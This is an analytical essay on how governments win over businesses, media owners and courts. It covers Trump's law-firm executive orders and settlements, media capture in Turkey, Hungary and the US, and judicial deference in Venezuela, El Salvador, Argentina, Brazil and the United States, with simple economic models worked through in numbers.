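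The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. A country where many independent private firms compete would fit both arguments, and Sinanoglu and colleagues say that the private sector should be diverse as well as large. One paper measures how much of the economy the state controls, while the other measures how many owners share the rest.

The statistics also can't show whether big companies have captured the state or the reverse. An autocrat may prefer a handful of big companies because they are easier to control, which would produce the same link between concentration and weak democracy. Katic and Mizruchi accept this possibility and find some evidence that less democratic countries later become more concentrated. Even their example of South Korea fits both theories. Its big family conglomerates paid politicians for decades, which looks like business buying the state, but they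 also depended on loans from state-controlled banks.

The papers disagree about whether business should stick together. Sinanoglu and colleagues want companies to act collectively to stop a government from abusing its regulatory powers, while Katic and Mizruchi see a united business community as a danger in itself. I doubt a general rule could settle this, because unity makes business more effective whatever it wants. Unity would be useful if companies feared an aggrandizer, but would make things worse if they preferred him. German companies in 1933 had dense ties through shared board members, and those ties did nothing obvious to protect democracy.

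### The American law firms

In March and April 2025, Trump issued executive orders against law firms that had employed his opponents or taken cases he disliked. According to CBS News' *Justice Department moves to drop defense of Trump's executive orders*, Perkins Coie had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, and WilmerHale and Jenner & Block had employed lawyers who investigated Russian interference in that year's election. Susman Godfrey had represented a voting-machine company that sued Fox News over false claims about the 2020 election. The orders suspended the lawyers' security clearances, restricted their access to federal buildings and officials, and required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms.

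The requirement for contractors probably frightened the law firms most, because it affected their clients. A large company that depends on federal contracts could avoid trouble by switching to another law firm.

| Firms | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perkins Coie, WilmerHale, Jenner & Block, Susman Godfrey | Sued | All four won in the district court, and the government appealed |
| Paul Weiss | Settled after Trump had issued an order against it | Pledged $40 million in free legal work, and Trump withdrew the order |
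| Skadden, Willkie, Milbank, Cadwalader | Settled before any order | Pledged $100 million each in free legal work |
| Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, Simpson Thacher, A&O Shearman | Settled before any order | Pledged $125 million each in free legal work |

Fear of losing in court can't be the only reason the firms settled. A judge had temporarily blocked much of the order against Perkins Coie about a week before Paul Weiss made its deal. Brad Karp, Paul Weiss's chairman, told colleagues that even winning in court would not have solved the problem, because clients would still have seen the firm as out of favour with the administration.

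Suppose a firm with $2 billion in annual revenue fears that an order would drive away clients who bring in $200 million of it. Settling for $40 million is cheaper than fighting if the firm thinks the chance of losing those clients is above 20 percent. Now suppose its rivals promise not to take its clients, and this lowers the chance to 10 percent. Fighting would then cost $20 million on average, half as much as settling, so the firm fights.

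But each rival would have to give up fees to keep that promise. The firms therefore face a harder problem than the ten deputies, who were content to vote no once enough colleagues had joined them. A law firm can gain by taking a competitor's clients even if every other firm stands by the competitor. Karp said he had hoped the profession would rally around Paul Weiss, but other firms had tried to recruit its lawyers and win over its clients.

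In April 2025 more than 500 law firms signed a joint brief supporting Perkins Coie, but none of the ten largest by revenue did. The biggest firms had the most to lose from an executive order against them, and their signatures would have strengthened the brief the most.

The pledges also got larger. Paul Weiss, already under an order, promised $40 million, while firms not yet named in any order promised $100 million or more within weeks. Perhaps Trump had learned that firms would give in, or perhaps each deal made the remaining firms feel more alone. The figures may not mean much, though, because a firm gives up little by promising free work that nobody ever asks for. *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals* (Masnick, 2026), a highly critical piece, says it is unclear whether much of the work has been done.

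The firms' reluctance to oppose Trump in court may have helped him more than their free work. Masnick cites the legal journalist David Lat, who found that the largest firms were mostly missing from the many lawsuits against the administration's policies. Smaller firms have taken on much of that work, and Law360's *Boutique Firms Emerge As Trump Admin's 'Achilles' Heel'* describes them as less afraid of retribution. A president has less leverage over a small firm with few corporate clients. So Trump's opponents could still find lawyers, but he could make it harder for them to hire the firms with the most staff and money.

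The four firms that sued have not yet won for good. In March 2026 the Justice Department told the appeals court that it would drop its appeals, then reversed that decision a day later without explaining why. By the end of that week it had asked the court to restore the orders, as CBS News' *DOJ asks appeals court to restore Trump's executive orders targeting law firms* reported. It mainly argues that decisions about security clearances belong to the president and that agencies may investigate discrimination in hiring. At a hearing in May, the firms' lawyer, Paul Clement, replied that lawyers can't properly represent their clients "while walking on eggshells for fear of reprisals", according to Associated Press' *Law firms urge appeals court to keep blocking Trump’s sanctions against them* (2026).

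The appeals court had apparently still not ruled by 19 November 2026, when Clement said the case could go to the Supreme Court, particularly if the appeals judges were divided (Simson, 2026, *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*). The American Bar Association is also suing over the orders, with Susman Godfrey as its lawyers. In October, a judge refused to disqualify the firm from the case (Keckley, 2026, *Court Denies Gov't Bid To DQ Susman Godfrey In ABA's Suit*).

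More evidence about the deals may come out soon. On 17 November, *White House Ordered To Provide Docs On BigLaw Deals* (Knezevich, 2026) reported that a federal judge had ordered the White House to produce its communications about the orders and the deals. These records might show what officials threatened or promised in private. So far, outsiders have had to infer this from who settled and when.

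### Lost cohesion or quiet approval?

Other large companies also dealt with Trump one at a time. Several media companies paid to settle lawsuits he had brought. In August 2025 Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, stood beside him to announce another $100 billion of investment in the United States, and Trump said that companies like Apple would be exempt from his planned tariff on computer chips. An exemption is worth more to a company if its competitors don't have one, so each company has a reason to negotiate alone.

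In earlier work, which Katic and Mizruchi summarise, Mark Mizruchi argues that large American corporations were relatively cohesive in the three decades after the Second World War and took a moderate, pragmatic approach to politics. Banks helped hold them together. Companies that shared directors with the same banks tended to donate to the same candidates and take similar positions before Congress. Those networks have since thinned out, and on this view no group of executives is left that could organise a common defence.

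This fits the law firms' failure to unite, but it is hard to test because no postwar president attacked large law firms in the same way. Mizruchi also credits a strong labour movement and a widely respected government with keeping business moderate in those years. Without them, cohesion might have made companies better at pursuing their own interests, which he and Katic warn about in their paper.

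The rival explanation is that many executives kept quiet because they approved of much of what Trump was doing. They wanted lower taxes and lighter regulation, and they got some of both. On this view, they didn't organise because they had no wish to resist. This is plausible for banks and oil companies, but less so for the law firms. Karp, for example, had been a prominent fundraiser for Democrats.

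Tariffs are a better test because they hurt many companies that liked Trump's other policies. Large importers complained about the cost, but the businesses that took the challenge to the Supreme Court in 2025 were small, including a wine importer and a maker of educational toys. Approval can't explain why the large importers left the lawsuit to them, but fear of retaliation or hope of a private exemption could.

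## How do governments win over the owners of news media?

A media owner who makes peace with a president can keep a scandal from millions of voters, while an importer can offer him little beyond silence about tariffs. Media capture is the control of news coverage through owners' interests instead of open censorship. *The Architecture of Media Capture* (Dragomir, 2026) traces the word "capture" to regulatory economics, where a "captured" agency serves the industry it is supposed to regulate.

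### The price of silence

Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand*, model how much a politician would have to pay news outlets to keep quiet. The politician in office is either good or bad, and voters can't tell which before the election. If he is bad, the country's news outlets may find proof of it. Outlets can't invent evidence, so a good politician has nothing to suppress. A bad one privately offers each outlet money to suppress the proof. Voters then read what the outlets publish and decide whether to keep him.

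The outlets that publish the story share an audience worth *a* in total. Suppose there are four outlets and *a* is 10. If all four publish, each earns 2.5, but each owner demands 10 to keep quiet. This is because one outlet is enough to expose the politician, as with Peru's television channels, so he pays only if he expects to silence everyone. An owner who receives an offer can therefore assume that the other three are keeping quiet, and that he would have the whole audience if he published.

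Getting the money to an owner also has a cost, such as the risk of prosecution. Write *τ* for what the politician gives up for each unit that reaches the owner, *n* for the number of outlets and *r* for what staying in office is worth to him. Buying every outlet pays when

*n* × *τ* × *a* < *r*.

If *r* is 100 and *τ* is 2, each outlet costs 20. Four outlets cost 80, so he buys them all. Six would cost 120, so he buys none and risks being voted out. The two extra outlets protect the public even though they don't increase the total audience.

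Having several outlets raises the cost of silencing the press only if they have separate owners. One person who owned all four outlets would still earn just 10 by publishing, so his silence would cost the government 20 instead of 80. A government that helps its friends buy up the press therefore reduces what it will later have to pay for silence.

Besley and Prat compare 88 countries. Where the five largest newspapers had more than three quarters of the market, the president or prime minister had been in office for 10.8 years on average, against 5.3 years elsewhere. This is consistent with concentration helping leaders stay in office, but the evidence is crude, as Besley and Prat acknowledge, because a long-serving leader can also cause the concentration.

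A government can offer access instead of money. A prime minister might promise an exclusive interview to every outlet that drops a story, but the interviews become less valuable as more outlets get them, so this too works best where there are few outlets.

### Owners with other businesses

The cost *τ* depends heavily on the owner's other businesses. Cash bribes are illegal, and anyone can count the advertisements a government buys. But if a newspaper's owner also builds motorways, a minister can give him a contract that some builder was going to get anyway. Suppose this lowers *τ* from 2 to 0.5. Each outlet then costs 5, and a politician who could afford five outlets can afford twenty. Until 2003 the Fiat group controlled two of Italy's three leading newspapers, and Besley and Prat point out that a car maker gains from import restrictions, subsidies for new cars and spending on roads. They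 expect foreign owners, and companies with many small shareholders, to be harder to win over.

An owner's other businesses also give a government something to threaten. If his newspaper earns him $2 million a year and his construction company earns him $50 million, losing a tenth of the construction profits costs him $5 million, which is more than he would lose if the newspaper closed.

Aydın Doğan, once Turkey's most powerful media owner, owned the newspaper *Hürriyet* and the channels Kanal D and CNN Türk, and also had large interests in energy. In 2008 his papers prominently covered a German fraud case involving a charity linked to Erdoğan's circle, and Erdoğan called for a boycott of the papers. In 2009 the tax authorities fined Doğan's group roughly $500 million, and later that year about $2.5 billion more. Doğan sold two newspapers in 2011. In the spring of 2018, shortly before a presidential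 election, he sold the rest of his main media business for about $900 million to Demirören, a conglomerate with energy and property interests. A state-owned bank reportedly lent Demirören much of the money.

The sequence is hard to explain without politics, though the government said the fines were an ordinary tax matter, and Doğan, who was 81 when he sold, may have wanted to retire. The sale also gave the government more lasting influence than frightening Doğan had, because the new owner, Demirören, depended on the state for credit and had every reason to want Erdoğan re-elected.

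### What Hungary's advertising shows

Hungary's government rewarded friendly owners with advertising, which researchers can measure. *Media Capture through Favor Exchange* (Szeidl and Szucs, 2017), a working paper, compares advertising by state-owned firms, such as the national lottery, with advertising by private firms from 1994 to 2016. Private firms generally advertise where the readers are, so if state-owned firms move their advertising when an outlet changes hands and private firms don't, a change in readership can't be the reason.

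Until 2015 most of the media close to Fidesz belonged to the business group of Lajos Simicska, Orbán's former college roommate. When the right was in power, state-owned firms shifted a larger share of their newspaper advertising to Simicska's daily, *Magyar Nemzet*, from its left-wing rival. This shift was 37 percentage points larger than the one at private firms.

| Event | State-owned firms | Private firms |
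|---|---|---|
| Simicska's partner bought *Metropol*, a free tabloid, in 2011 | Its share of their newspaper advertising rose from 20% to 50% in a month | Its share stayed low |
| Fidesz won the 2010 election, a year after Simicska had bought billboard companies | His billboards' share rose from 30% to over 80% | His share stayed below 30% |
| Simicska fell out with Orbán in February 2015 | The share of his two dailies fell from 60% to 20% | No comparable change |

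The billboards help rule out the possibility that ministers were simply supporting newspapers they agreed with, because a billboard has no editorial line.

To measure what the government got in return, Szeidl and Szucs searched the papers' websites for articles about corruption scandals. After the quarrel, *Magyar Nemzet* increased the share of its articles that covered the scandals by 1.25 percentage points relative to a right-wing daily that Simicska didn't own, which almost closed the gap with the main left-wing daily. In 2016, investors connected to the central bank's governor, an ally of Orbán, bought the news site Origo. State-owned firms then raised Origo's share of their advertising by 49 to 61 points relative to private firms, and its corruption coverage fell by 1.65 points relative to Index, its main competitor.

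These figures show that coverage followed ownership and political connections, but they don't prove that advertising bought the coverage. Simicska had just insulted the prime minister in the press and might have printed the scandals out of anger, and Origo's new owners might have buried them without getting anything in return. *Media Capture Through Favor Exchange* (Szeidl and Szucs, 2021), the published version, uses a statistical model to separate the owner's views from the exchange of favours, and finds that both matter. It also suggests that the two are connected, because state advertising makes owning a newspaper more profitable for people who already support the government.

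The working paper also estimates *τ*. Each dollar of benefit to a connected outlet cost the government about $1.90, because the state-owned firms were advertising in the wrong places. That is close to the 2 in the example above, and high compared with a well-placed contract. By the later Orbán years, friendly outlets could collect billions of forints in state advertising without much of an audience, according to Telex's *Fidesz-friendly media outlets did not necessarily need readers to attract billions* (2026).

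### Hundreds of outlets in one foundation

After losing Simicska, Orbán's side divided its media among several businessmen who had no direct business ties to one another. Szeidl and Szucs compare this to divide and rule, since no single owner could do as much damage by leaving. The arrangement didn't last long. On 28 November 2018 the owners began transferring their companies to the new Central European Press and Media Foundation (KESMA). People close to Fidesz ran it, including one of the party's members of parliament, according to OSW's *Consolidation of the pro-government media in Hungary* (2018). The Orange Files' *The Central European Press and Media Foundation* counts 476 outlets in KESMA, among them Origo, two television stations and several national newspapers. The large commercial channel TV2 stayed outside, though its owner also supported the government.

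A merger of this size would normally have gone to the competition authority, GVH. On 5 December the government declared the merger to be of "national strategic importance", and GVH announced that it would not open proceedings. The government explained that saving the country's print media culture was in the public interest, as quoted in agribusiness.hu's *Govt exempts Central European Press and Media Foundation acquisitions from competition oversight*.

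The former owners got no payment. IPI's *The rise of KESMA* describes the transfers as donations from owners who all had close ties to Fidesz, including Mészáros, the gas fitter turned contractor. They may have given the outlets away because the outlets were worth little without state advertising, or because the owners had been holding them on the party's behalf all along. In either case, the owners would have been poor candidates for hold-up. A foundation also has no owner who might quarrel with the prime minister, as Simicska did.

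Events after Fidesz lost power support the first explanation. Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Orbán in April 2026, and state advertising dried up. *Metropol* closed and *Magyar Nemzet* became a weekly, according to *Հունգարական լրատվամիջոցները խառնաշփոթի մեջ են* (2026), from the Armenian news site mitk.am. TV2 dismissed its news director and dropped its main news programme. The channel's owner blamed damage to the programme's brand, according to Newsbeast's *Ο Μάγιαρ περιορίζει την κρατική διαφήμιση στο μιντιακό οικοδόμημα του Όρμπαν*.

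### The American settlements

In the United States, the money has gone the other way, from media companies to the president. Trump sued several of them, and they paid to settle while the government had decisions to make about their businesses.

| Company | Payment | Trump's complaint | Government decisions at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News, owned by Disney | December 2024: $15 million towards a presidential library, plus $1 million in legal fees | An anchor said a jury had found Trump liable for rape, when it had found him liable for sexual abuse | Licences for ABC's local stations, which Trump had threatened |
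| Meta | January 2025: $25 million, most of it for the library | Facebook and Instagram suspended him after the attack on the Capitol | A federal antitrust case |
| Paramount, owner of CBS | July 2025: $16 million, mostly for the library | CBS's editing of an interview with Kamala Harris | Approval of an $8 billion merger with Skydance |
| YouTube, owned by Google | September 2025: $24.5 million, most of it for a White House ballroom | YouTube suspended his account | Federal antitrust cases |

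Disney had ordinary legal reasons to settle. ABC's anchor had misstated the verdict, a judge had refused to dismiss the case, and the anchor and Trump were both about to testify under oath. Meta doesn't seem to have gained much from its payment, since its antitrust trial still opened in April 2025. Neither Meta nor Google admitted wrongdoing.

Paramount is the most suspicious case. Many lawyers thought Trump's claim was weak. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, approved the merger about three weeks after the settlement. Paramount said the lawsuit was "completely separate from, and unrelated to" the merger, and one of its chief executives told shareholders that companies settle to avoid the cost and unpredictability of a trial. That may be true, but the merger would have made settling attractive even if Paramount had been sure of winning. If the merger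 was worth $1 billion to Paramount's owners, the $16 million settlement was a good investment if it raised the chance of approval by more than 1.6 percentage points. No public document shows that anyone at the FCC asked for the payment.

A settlement doesn't by itself change the news, so evidence about coverage matters more. Before the deal, the executive producer of CBS's *60 Minutes* resigned, saying he could no longer make independent decisions about the programme. To win approval, Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias. The new owners made Bari Weiss, a critic of the mainstream media, editor-in-chief of CBS News, and in December 2025 she pulled a report about a prison in El Salvador that held migrants deported by Trump. She said the report needed more work, but the correspondent called the decision political. CBS broadcast it the following month. We would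 learn more from a count of stories, like the one done for *Magyar Nemzet*, than from any of these episodes.

Paramount also had reason to stay on good terms with the government after the merger, because a company that keeps buying others needs repeated approvals. In December 2025 it bid for Warner Bros. Discovery, which owns CNN, and that deal would need an antitrust review.

Jeff Bezos, who owns *The Washington Post*, shows how an owner's other businesses can create a conflict of interest even without a lawsuit. In October 2024 he stopped the paper from endorsing Harris. Executives of his space company, Blue Origin, met Trump on the day this was announced. Bezos said he hadn't known about the meeting and that there was no deal of any kind, but he conceded that his other interests made him a less than ideal owner. More than 200,000 people cancelled their subscriptions. If each paid $100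 a year, which is a guess, that cost the paper about $20 million in annual revenue. In April 2025 Blue Origin won military launch contracts worth over $2 billion. It was one of three winners and might have won them anyway, but the comparison shows how small the newspaper's income is next to the rest of his business.

Pressure from audiences can sometimes outweigh pressure from the government. In September 2025 the FCC's chairman threatened action over remarks by the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel. Nexstar, which owned many ABC affiliates and needed the FCC's approval for a $6.2 billion merger, said it would stop showing his programme, but denied having discussed the decision with the FCC. ABC suspended Kimmel, viewers protested and cancelled Disney subscriptions, and he was back on ABC in less than a week. When Trump sued *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025, both said they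 would defend themselves in court. The theory would predict this of the *Times*, which has few other businesses, but less so of the *Journal*, because the Murdoch family, which controls it, also controls Fox and its broadcast licences.

### Has the internet made silence too expensive?

Besley and Prat also consider what happens when anyone can start an outlet by paying a fixed cost *c*. If *q* is the chance of finding proof against a bad politician, the audience can support roughly *q* × *a* / *c* outlets. With *q* at 0.4, *a* at 10 and *c* at 1, it can support four, few enough for the politician in the earlier example to buy. If websites cut *c* to 0.25, it can support sixteen, far more than he can afford.

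Something similar happened in Hungary in 2024. The news site 444 revealed that President Katalin Novák had pardoned a man who helped cover up sexual abuse at a children's home, and she resigned within days. A little-known Fidesz insider, Magyar, then became famous through an interview on the YouTube channel Partizán. Two years later his party, Tisza, won 136 of the 199 seats in parliament, with 98 percent of precincts counted. Magyar said that neither state television nor the big pro-Fidesz channels had invited him on in the previous year and a half (Lupa.cz's *Nový maďarský premiér hodlá pozastavit zpravodajství státních médií*).

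Transitions' *Diminishing Returns on Media Capture* argues that thousands of creators with their own audiences and incomes are harder to buy than a few publishers. Fidesz instead tried to drown them out with online ads. Government-affiliated actors accounted for 87 percent of the 4.1 billion forints spent on Google and Meta ads in Hungary in the first nine months of 2025. Then Meta stopped carrying political advertising in the European Union, Google did much the same, and the party lost its main way of reaching people who weren't looking for its content. The article also attributes Orbán's defeat to the economy, corruption and the pardon scandal, so we can't tell how many votes he lost because of the change in media.

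Hungary also had critical websites and a large foreign-owned television channel when Orbán won in 2014, 2018 and 2022. According to the model, the money he spent on controlling the media should have gained him nothing unless he silenced every critical outlet. It evidently did help him, because voters don't all see the same news and many don't believe what the other side's outlets report. A government can therefore benefit from capturing most of the media even when the rest stay free.

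The internet can also make outlets cheaper to buy off. As advertising moves to Google and Meta, *a* falls, and a newspaper that earns little from a scoop needs little compensation for dropping it. Although there are thousands of creators, they reach most of their audience through a few platforms, whose owners have their own antitrust cases and mergers to worry about.

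## When do judges side with the leader they are meant to check?

Courts have approved many of the measures that kept elected strongmen in power, even though one would expect judges to be harder to win over than media owners. Judges rarely own construction companies or television channels, and in many countries nobody can lawfully remove them before they retire.

Sometimes the judges who side with a leader are ones he put on the court. He can replace judges or add enough new ones to outvote the old, and Riedl and colleagues describe such packing as typical once his party controls the legislature. Only a judge who keeps her seat and gives way has abdicated. In practice, packing and abdication overlap, because many judges give way for fear of losing their seats. Peru's "provisional" judges, whom the government could dismiss, are an example.

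### Why a sitting judge gives way

Judges' most obvious motive for siding with the leader is to keep their jobs. The political scientist Gretchen Helmke reports in *The Logic of Strategic Defection* (2002) that Argentina's Supreme Court justices lasted 5.6 years on average after the Perón era, compared with 16.3 years for American justices, although both constitutions promise tenure for life. In *The Dynamics of Defection* (2009), she quotes an anonymous Argentine justice as saying that "everything is subject to appeal, thus everything is subject to impeachment."

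A judge may also side with a president out of fear for the court's authority. Courts have no police or money of their own, and their rulings work largely because people expect others to obey them. If a president ignores one ruling and nothing happens, everyone learns that he can ignore the next. Suppose a court thinks there is a 70 percent chance that he will obey a ruling against him. The court gains 10 if he obeys and loses 30 in future authority if he doesn't. The ruling is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 on average, so the court avoids the confrontation even though he would probably obey.

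Some judges agree with the leader. Others defer out of habit, because they were trained to leave emergencies, elections and foreign affairs mostly to politicians. This habit does little harm while voters can still remove the politicians, but it helps a leader who is expanding his own power, even if the judges work as they did before.

Judges who defer for different reasons handle cases differently. A judge who defers out of habit upholds the policies of both parties, including ones she dislikes. Frightened judges delay, or rule that they lack jurisdiction, mainly in the cases the president cares about most.

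### Venezuela in 1999

Chávez won the presidency in December 1998 after promising a constituent assembly, an elected body that would write a new constitution. The 1961 constitution didn't provide for one, and both ways of changing it needed the consent of Congress, which his opponents controlled. Citizens therefore asked the Supreme Court whether voters could call an assembly without a constitutional amendment.

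The court answered on 19 January 1999, two weeks before Chávez took office. A week earlier its president, Cecilia Sosa, had said in a speech that the supremacy of the constitution needed a legal guarantee, according to the court's press release, *Discusion constitucional que se plantea no se opone a la soberania popular* (1999). But as the constitutional lawyer Allan Brewer-Carías, who later sat in the assembly as an opponent of Chávez, reads the two January decisions in *The 1999 Venezuelan Constitution-Making Process*, they did not say whether an amendment had to come first. They accepted that the government could hold a referendum on the idea and discussed in general terms the people's power to make constitutions. Brookings' *Hugo Chavez's Constitutional Legacy* says the court went further and placed the people's power above the constitution. Chávez took it that way too, according to Lawfare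 (2019).

On his first day in office he called a referendum that would let him alone decide how to elect the assembly, what it would do and how long it would sit. The court now tried to limit him by ruling that voters had to approve those terms and that the assembly would not have "original" power, meaning authority above the existing constitution. In April more than 80 percent of those voting approved the assembly, on a turnout of under 40 percent.

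The electoral rules favoured the largest group, because in each state voters could mark as many names as there were seats. Chávez's candidates won 65.8 percent of the vote and 94 percent of the seats. When the assembly met in August, it gave itself the power to limit or abolish any other institution, which the court had said it could not do. It then debated a plan to declare an emergency in the judiciary. The justices voted 8–6 to support the plan, "under pressure", according to the International Commission of Jurists' *Attacks on Justice 2000* (2001).

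Sosa resigned the same day (23 August according to the Commission, 24 August according to newspapers). She said the court had "committed suicide in order not to be assassinated", as quoted in Diana Kapiszewski's *The Infrastructure of Justice*. She had not consistently opposed Chávez. In April she had promised the assembly the court's "support and collaboration" if most Venezuelans wanted it, according to a press release from the Corte Suprema de Justicia (1999).

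The vote did not protect the court from the assembly. On 25 August the assembly created a commission to evaluate the justices and suspend lower judges, and one of the justices joined it. By the end of the year about 230 judges had been suspended or lost their posts. On 14 October the court upheld the assembly's authority over every other institution. About two months later the assembly replaced the court with a new tribunal, and almost all the justices lost their seats.

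### Could the court have stopped him?

Unlike Marin, who expected to lose seven to two, the eight justices in the August majority could have reversed the result if two of them had switched sides. But they probably doubted that anyone would enforce a ruling against the assembly, and events that week suggest they were right. *Chavez Accused of Clearing Way to Dictatorship* (Abel 1999) reports that the National Guard stopped members of Congress from holding an emergency session on 27 August, and that protesters nearby faced tear gas and water cannon. The court also had few defenders. According to Human Rights Watch's *The Courts*, the judiciary was so corrupt and discredited that even Chávez's fiercest critics supported drastic measures to clean it up. Some of the eight justices may also have thought such measures were needed.

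The court had a better chance in January, when Chávez did not yet command any troops. *The Trouble with Constituent Power in Latin America* (Landau 2018) argues that Chávez avoided the lawful procedure because it required the consent of Congress. A ruling that required this procedure might have forced him to negotiate. But *Putting “Abusive Constitutionalism” and Populism in Perspective* (Braver 2018) answers that Congress had already failed twice to reform the constitution, that citizens saw it as a tool of entrenched interests, and that only an elected assembly had the legitimacy to write a new one. If Braver is right, the court would have been defending an institution that few Venezuelans wanted to keep.

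In *Hannah Arendt in Venezuela* (2016), Braver argues that the electoral rule was the turning point, and that the court should have acted on it instead of on the assembly's right to exist. With seats in proportion to votes, Chávez's side would have had about 86 of the 131 instead of 123. That is still a majority but two seats short of two thirds, so a two-thirds requirement for major decisions would have given his opponents a veto. This looks like the court's best option, because it would not have denied the public a vote. But an assembly willing to place itself above the constitution might have ignored the requirement too.

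### El Salvador's new judges

President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador had his judges removed rather than wait to see whether they would give way. The Constitutional Chamber, the five-judge part of the Supreme Court that reviews laws, ruled against his pandemic detentions in 2020. In February 2021 his party won 56 of the 84 seats in the legislature. The new legislature dismissed all five judges and the attorney general on 1 May, the day it first met. The judges declared their dismissal unconstitutional, but the police escorted their replacements into the court building.

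Four months later the new chamber ruled that a president could serve two terms in a row, which most lawyers had thought the constitution forbade. Bukele won again in 2024 with about 85 percent of the vote.

The judges who were meant to check Bukele resisted until they lost their jobs. Their replacements, who issued the September ruling, owed him their seats, so that ruling only superficially resembles the Venezuelan court's decision in August. The gatekeepers who failed in El Salvador were the deputies of Bukele's own party. Better judges would hardly have helped there, whereas in Caracas two more votes would at least have put the court on record against the assembly.

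### Turning against a failing government

Fear of losing their jobs can also make judges rule against the government. In Argentina, the army replaced the whole Supreme Court after its coup in 1976, and the elected president Raúl Alfonsín replaced it again in 1983. In 1990 his successor, Carlos Menem, enlarged the court and appointed six of its nine justices. Helmke concluded that Argentine justices had more to fear from the next government than from the current one.

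Suppose a justice will suffer a loss of 10 if she rules for the government and its opponents then take office, or if she rules against it and it survives. If *p* is the government's chance of surviving, her expected loss is 10*p* if she rules against it and 10(1 − *p*) if she rules for it. She turns against it once *p* falls below one half, even if her opinion of the law hasn't changed. Helmke calls this strategic defection, and a judge with secure tenure has no such reason to do it.

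Helmke collected 7,562 votes by individual justices in 932 cases from 1976 to 1995. In each case, the state was a party or the dispute concerned a decree of the government then in office. Her main statistical models use about 4,000 of these votes.

| Government | Votes against it in earlier years | Votes against it in its last two years |
|---|---|---|
| Military, 1976–83 | 36% on average through 1980 | 48% in 1982, 46% in 1983 |
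| Alfonsín, 1983–89 | About 37% | 47% on average |
| Menem's first term, 1989–95 | Rising to 40% in 1993 | About 25% |

The first two governments were visibly failing before they left office. Menem was heading for re-election, and his justices became more loyal, as the theory predicts.

The changes were larger where more was at stake. In cases about the military government's own decrees, votes against it rose from 24 percent in 1981 to 48 percent in 1982. New appointments can't explain this, because the four justices who served both before and during the military's last two years themselves became 41 percentage points more likely to vote against it in decree cases. Adjusting for the kinds of case that reached the court barely changed the result for the military, but it reduced the increase under Alfonsín to about 6 points.

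The justices may also have been following public opinion, which had turned against both failing governments. Helmke accepts that her timing evidence can't fully separate this explanation from fear of the next government. Three governments in one country are a small sample, however many votes the justices cast.

She writes that a court without secure tenure is "completely captured" while the government is secure. Yet in her own data, more than a third of the votes went against the military even in its strong years, though many of those cases were about matters such as taxes and public employment. In decree cases, the justices cast no votes against the government in 1977 or 1978. In cases about people the military had detained or "disappeared", none of the 11 votes in 1981 went against it, but 69 percent of 39 votes did in 1982, when most of the killing was over.

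Insecure judges therefore tend to check a leader when he is already on his way out, when the check is least needed. The problem is worse with an aggrandizer, because each limit he removes improves his chance of staying in power and gives judges less reason to turn against him. Late defections still have some value, because a leader who is about to lose an election has the strongest motive to cancel or rig it, and he may need a court's approval to do so.

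Judges can also defect too early. A coup removed Chávez for 48 hours in April 2002. That August the new tribunal, whose members the constituent assembly had chosen, voted 11–8 to clear four officers of rebellion, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Venezuela Court Keeps Both Sides Guessing*. Perhaps some justices thought Chávez was finished, though they may just have disliked him. He stayed in power, and in 2004 lawyers regarded the tribunal as split ten to ten between his opponents and allies, according to Human Rights Watch. That year his supporters in the legislature enlarged it from 20 justices to 32 and let a simple majority of legislators choose the new ones. In 2017 the tribunal suspended the legislature's powers after the opposition had won control of it, according to the International Commission of Jurists' *The Supreme Court of Justice of Venezuela* (2017).

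### Courts that held

Some courts have stopped leaders who were still strong. In February 2010 Colombia's Constitutional Court voted 7–2 to block a referendum that would have let President Álvaro Uribe run for a third term. He was very popular and would probably have won, but he accepted the ruling.

Brazil's Supreme Court also ruled against Bolsonaro while he was president. In April 2020 it upheld the power of states and cities to impose pandemic restrictions that he opposed, and one justice, Alexandre de Moraes, stopped him from putting a family friend in charge of the federal police. In September 2021 Bolsonaro told a crowd that he would no longer obey Moraes, then backed down two days later. Moraes ran the electoral court during the 2022 election, which Bolsonaro narrowly lost. The electoral court later barred him from office, and in September 2025 a Supreme Court panel voted four to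 one to convict him of plotting a coup.

The Brazilian justices were in a much better position than those in Caracas. They could serve until 75, Bolsonaro appointed only two of the eleven, and he never had a disciplined party that could remove or outvote the others. The harshest measures came after he had lost power, as Helmke would expect. But the earlier clashes came while he still had a good chance of re-election.

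Party loyalty is another possible explanation, since presidents from the rival Workers' Party had appointed seven of the eleven justices on the court when Bolsonaro took office. But a conservative president had appointed Moraes. And in 2018, when the court voted 6–5 to let the Workers' Party's leader, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, go to prison, his party's presidents had appointed five of the six justices who voted against him.

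Critics say that the court defended democracy by methods no court should use. In March 2019 its president, without a request from prosecutors, opened an inquiry into false news and threats against the justices, which made the court victim, investigator and judge. He chose Moraes to run it instead of drawing lots. A month later Moraes ordered a magazine to take down an article about the court's president, though he soon reversed the order. In 2024 he blocked the social network X across Brazil for more than five weeks after it defied his orders. Prosecutors said the plotters had planned to kill Moraes, yet he sat on the panel that convicted Bolsonaro. The panel's dissenter, Luiz Fux, argued that the court had no jurisdiction over the case.

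The court's defenders reply that nobody else would act. From September 2019 the prosecutor general was Bolsonaro's own appointee and rarely acted against him. This is a fair defence of what the court did later, but not of how the inquiry began, because the previous prosecutor general had tried to close it. A court may have to go beyond its usual role when prosecutors fail to do their job. The danger is that these powers may next be used by a court packed by a leader who is trying to expand his own power.

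### The US Supreme Court

US Supreme Court justices have life tenure, which governments have respected in practice, so fear of losing their jobs should hardly affect them. Six of the nine are conservatives, and Trump appointed three of those six. Between July 2024 and February 2026, the court ruled both for and against him on presidential power.

| Date | Ruling | Vote | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
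| July 2024 | Presidents have immunity from prosecution for official acts | 6–3 | Trump |
| April 2025 | The government must "facilitate" the release of a man it had wrongly deported to El Salvador | No recorded dissent | The deported man |
| May 2025 | The government may not deport a group of Venezuelans under a 1798 wartime law while their case continues | 7–2 | The detainees |
| May 2025 | Trump may remove members of two independent labour boards while their lawsuits continue | 6–3 | Trump |
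| June 2025 | District judges generally may not block a policy for people who haven't sued | 6–3 | Trump |
| December 2025 | Trump may not deploy the National Guard around Chicago while the case continues | 6–3 | Illinois |
| February 2026 | An emergency-powers law does not let the president impose tariffs | 6–3 | Importers |

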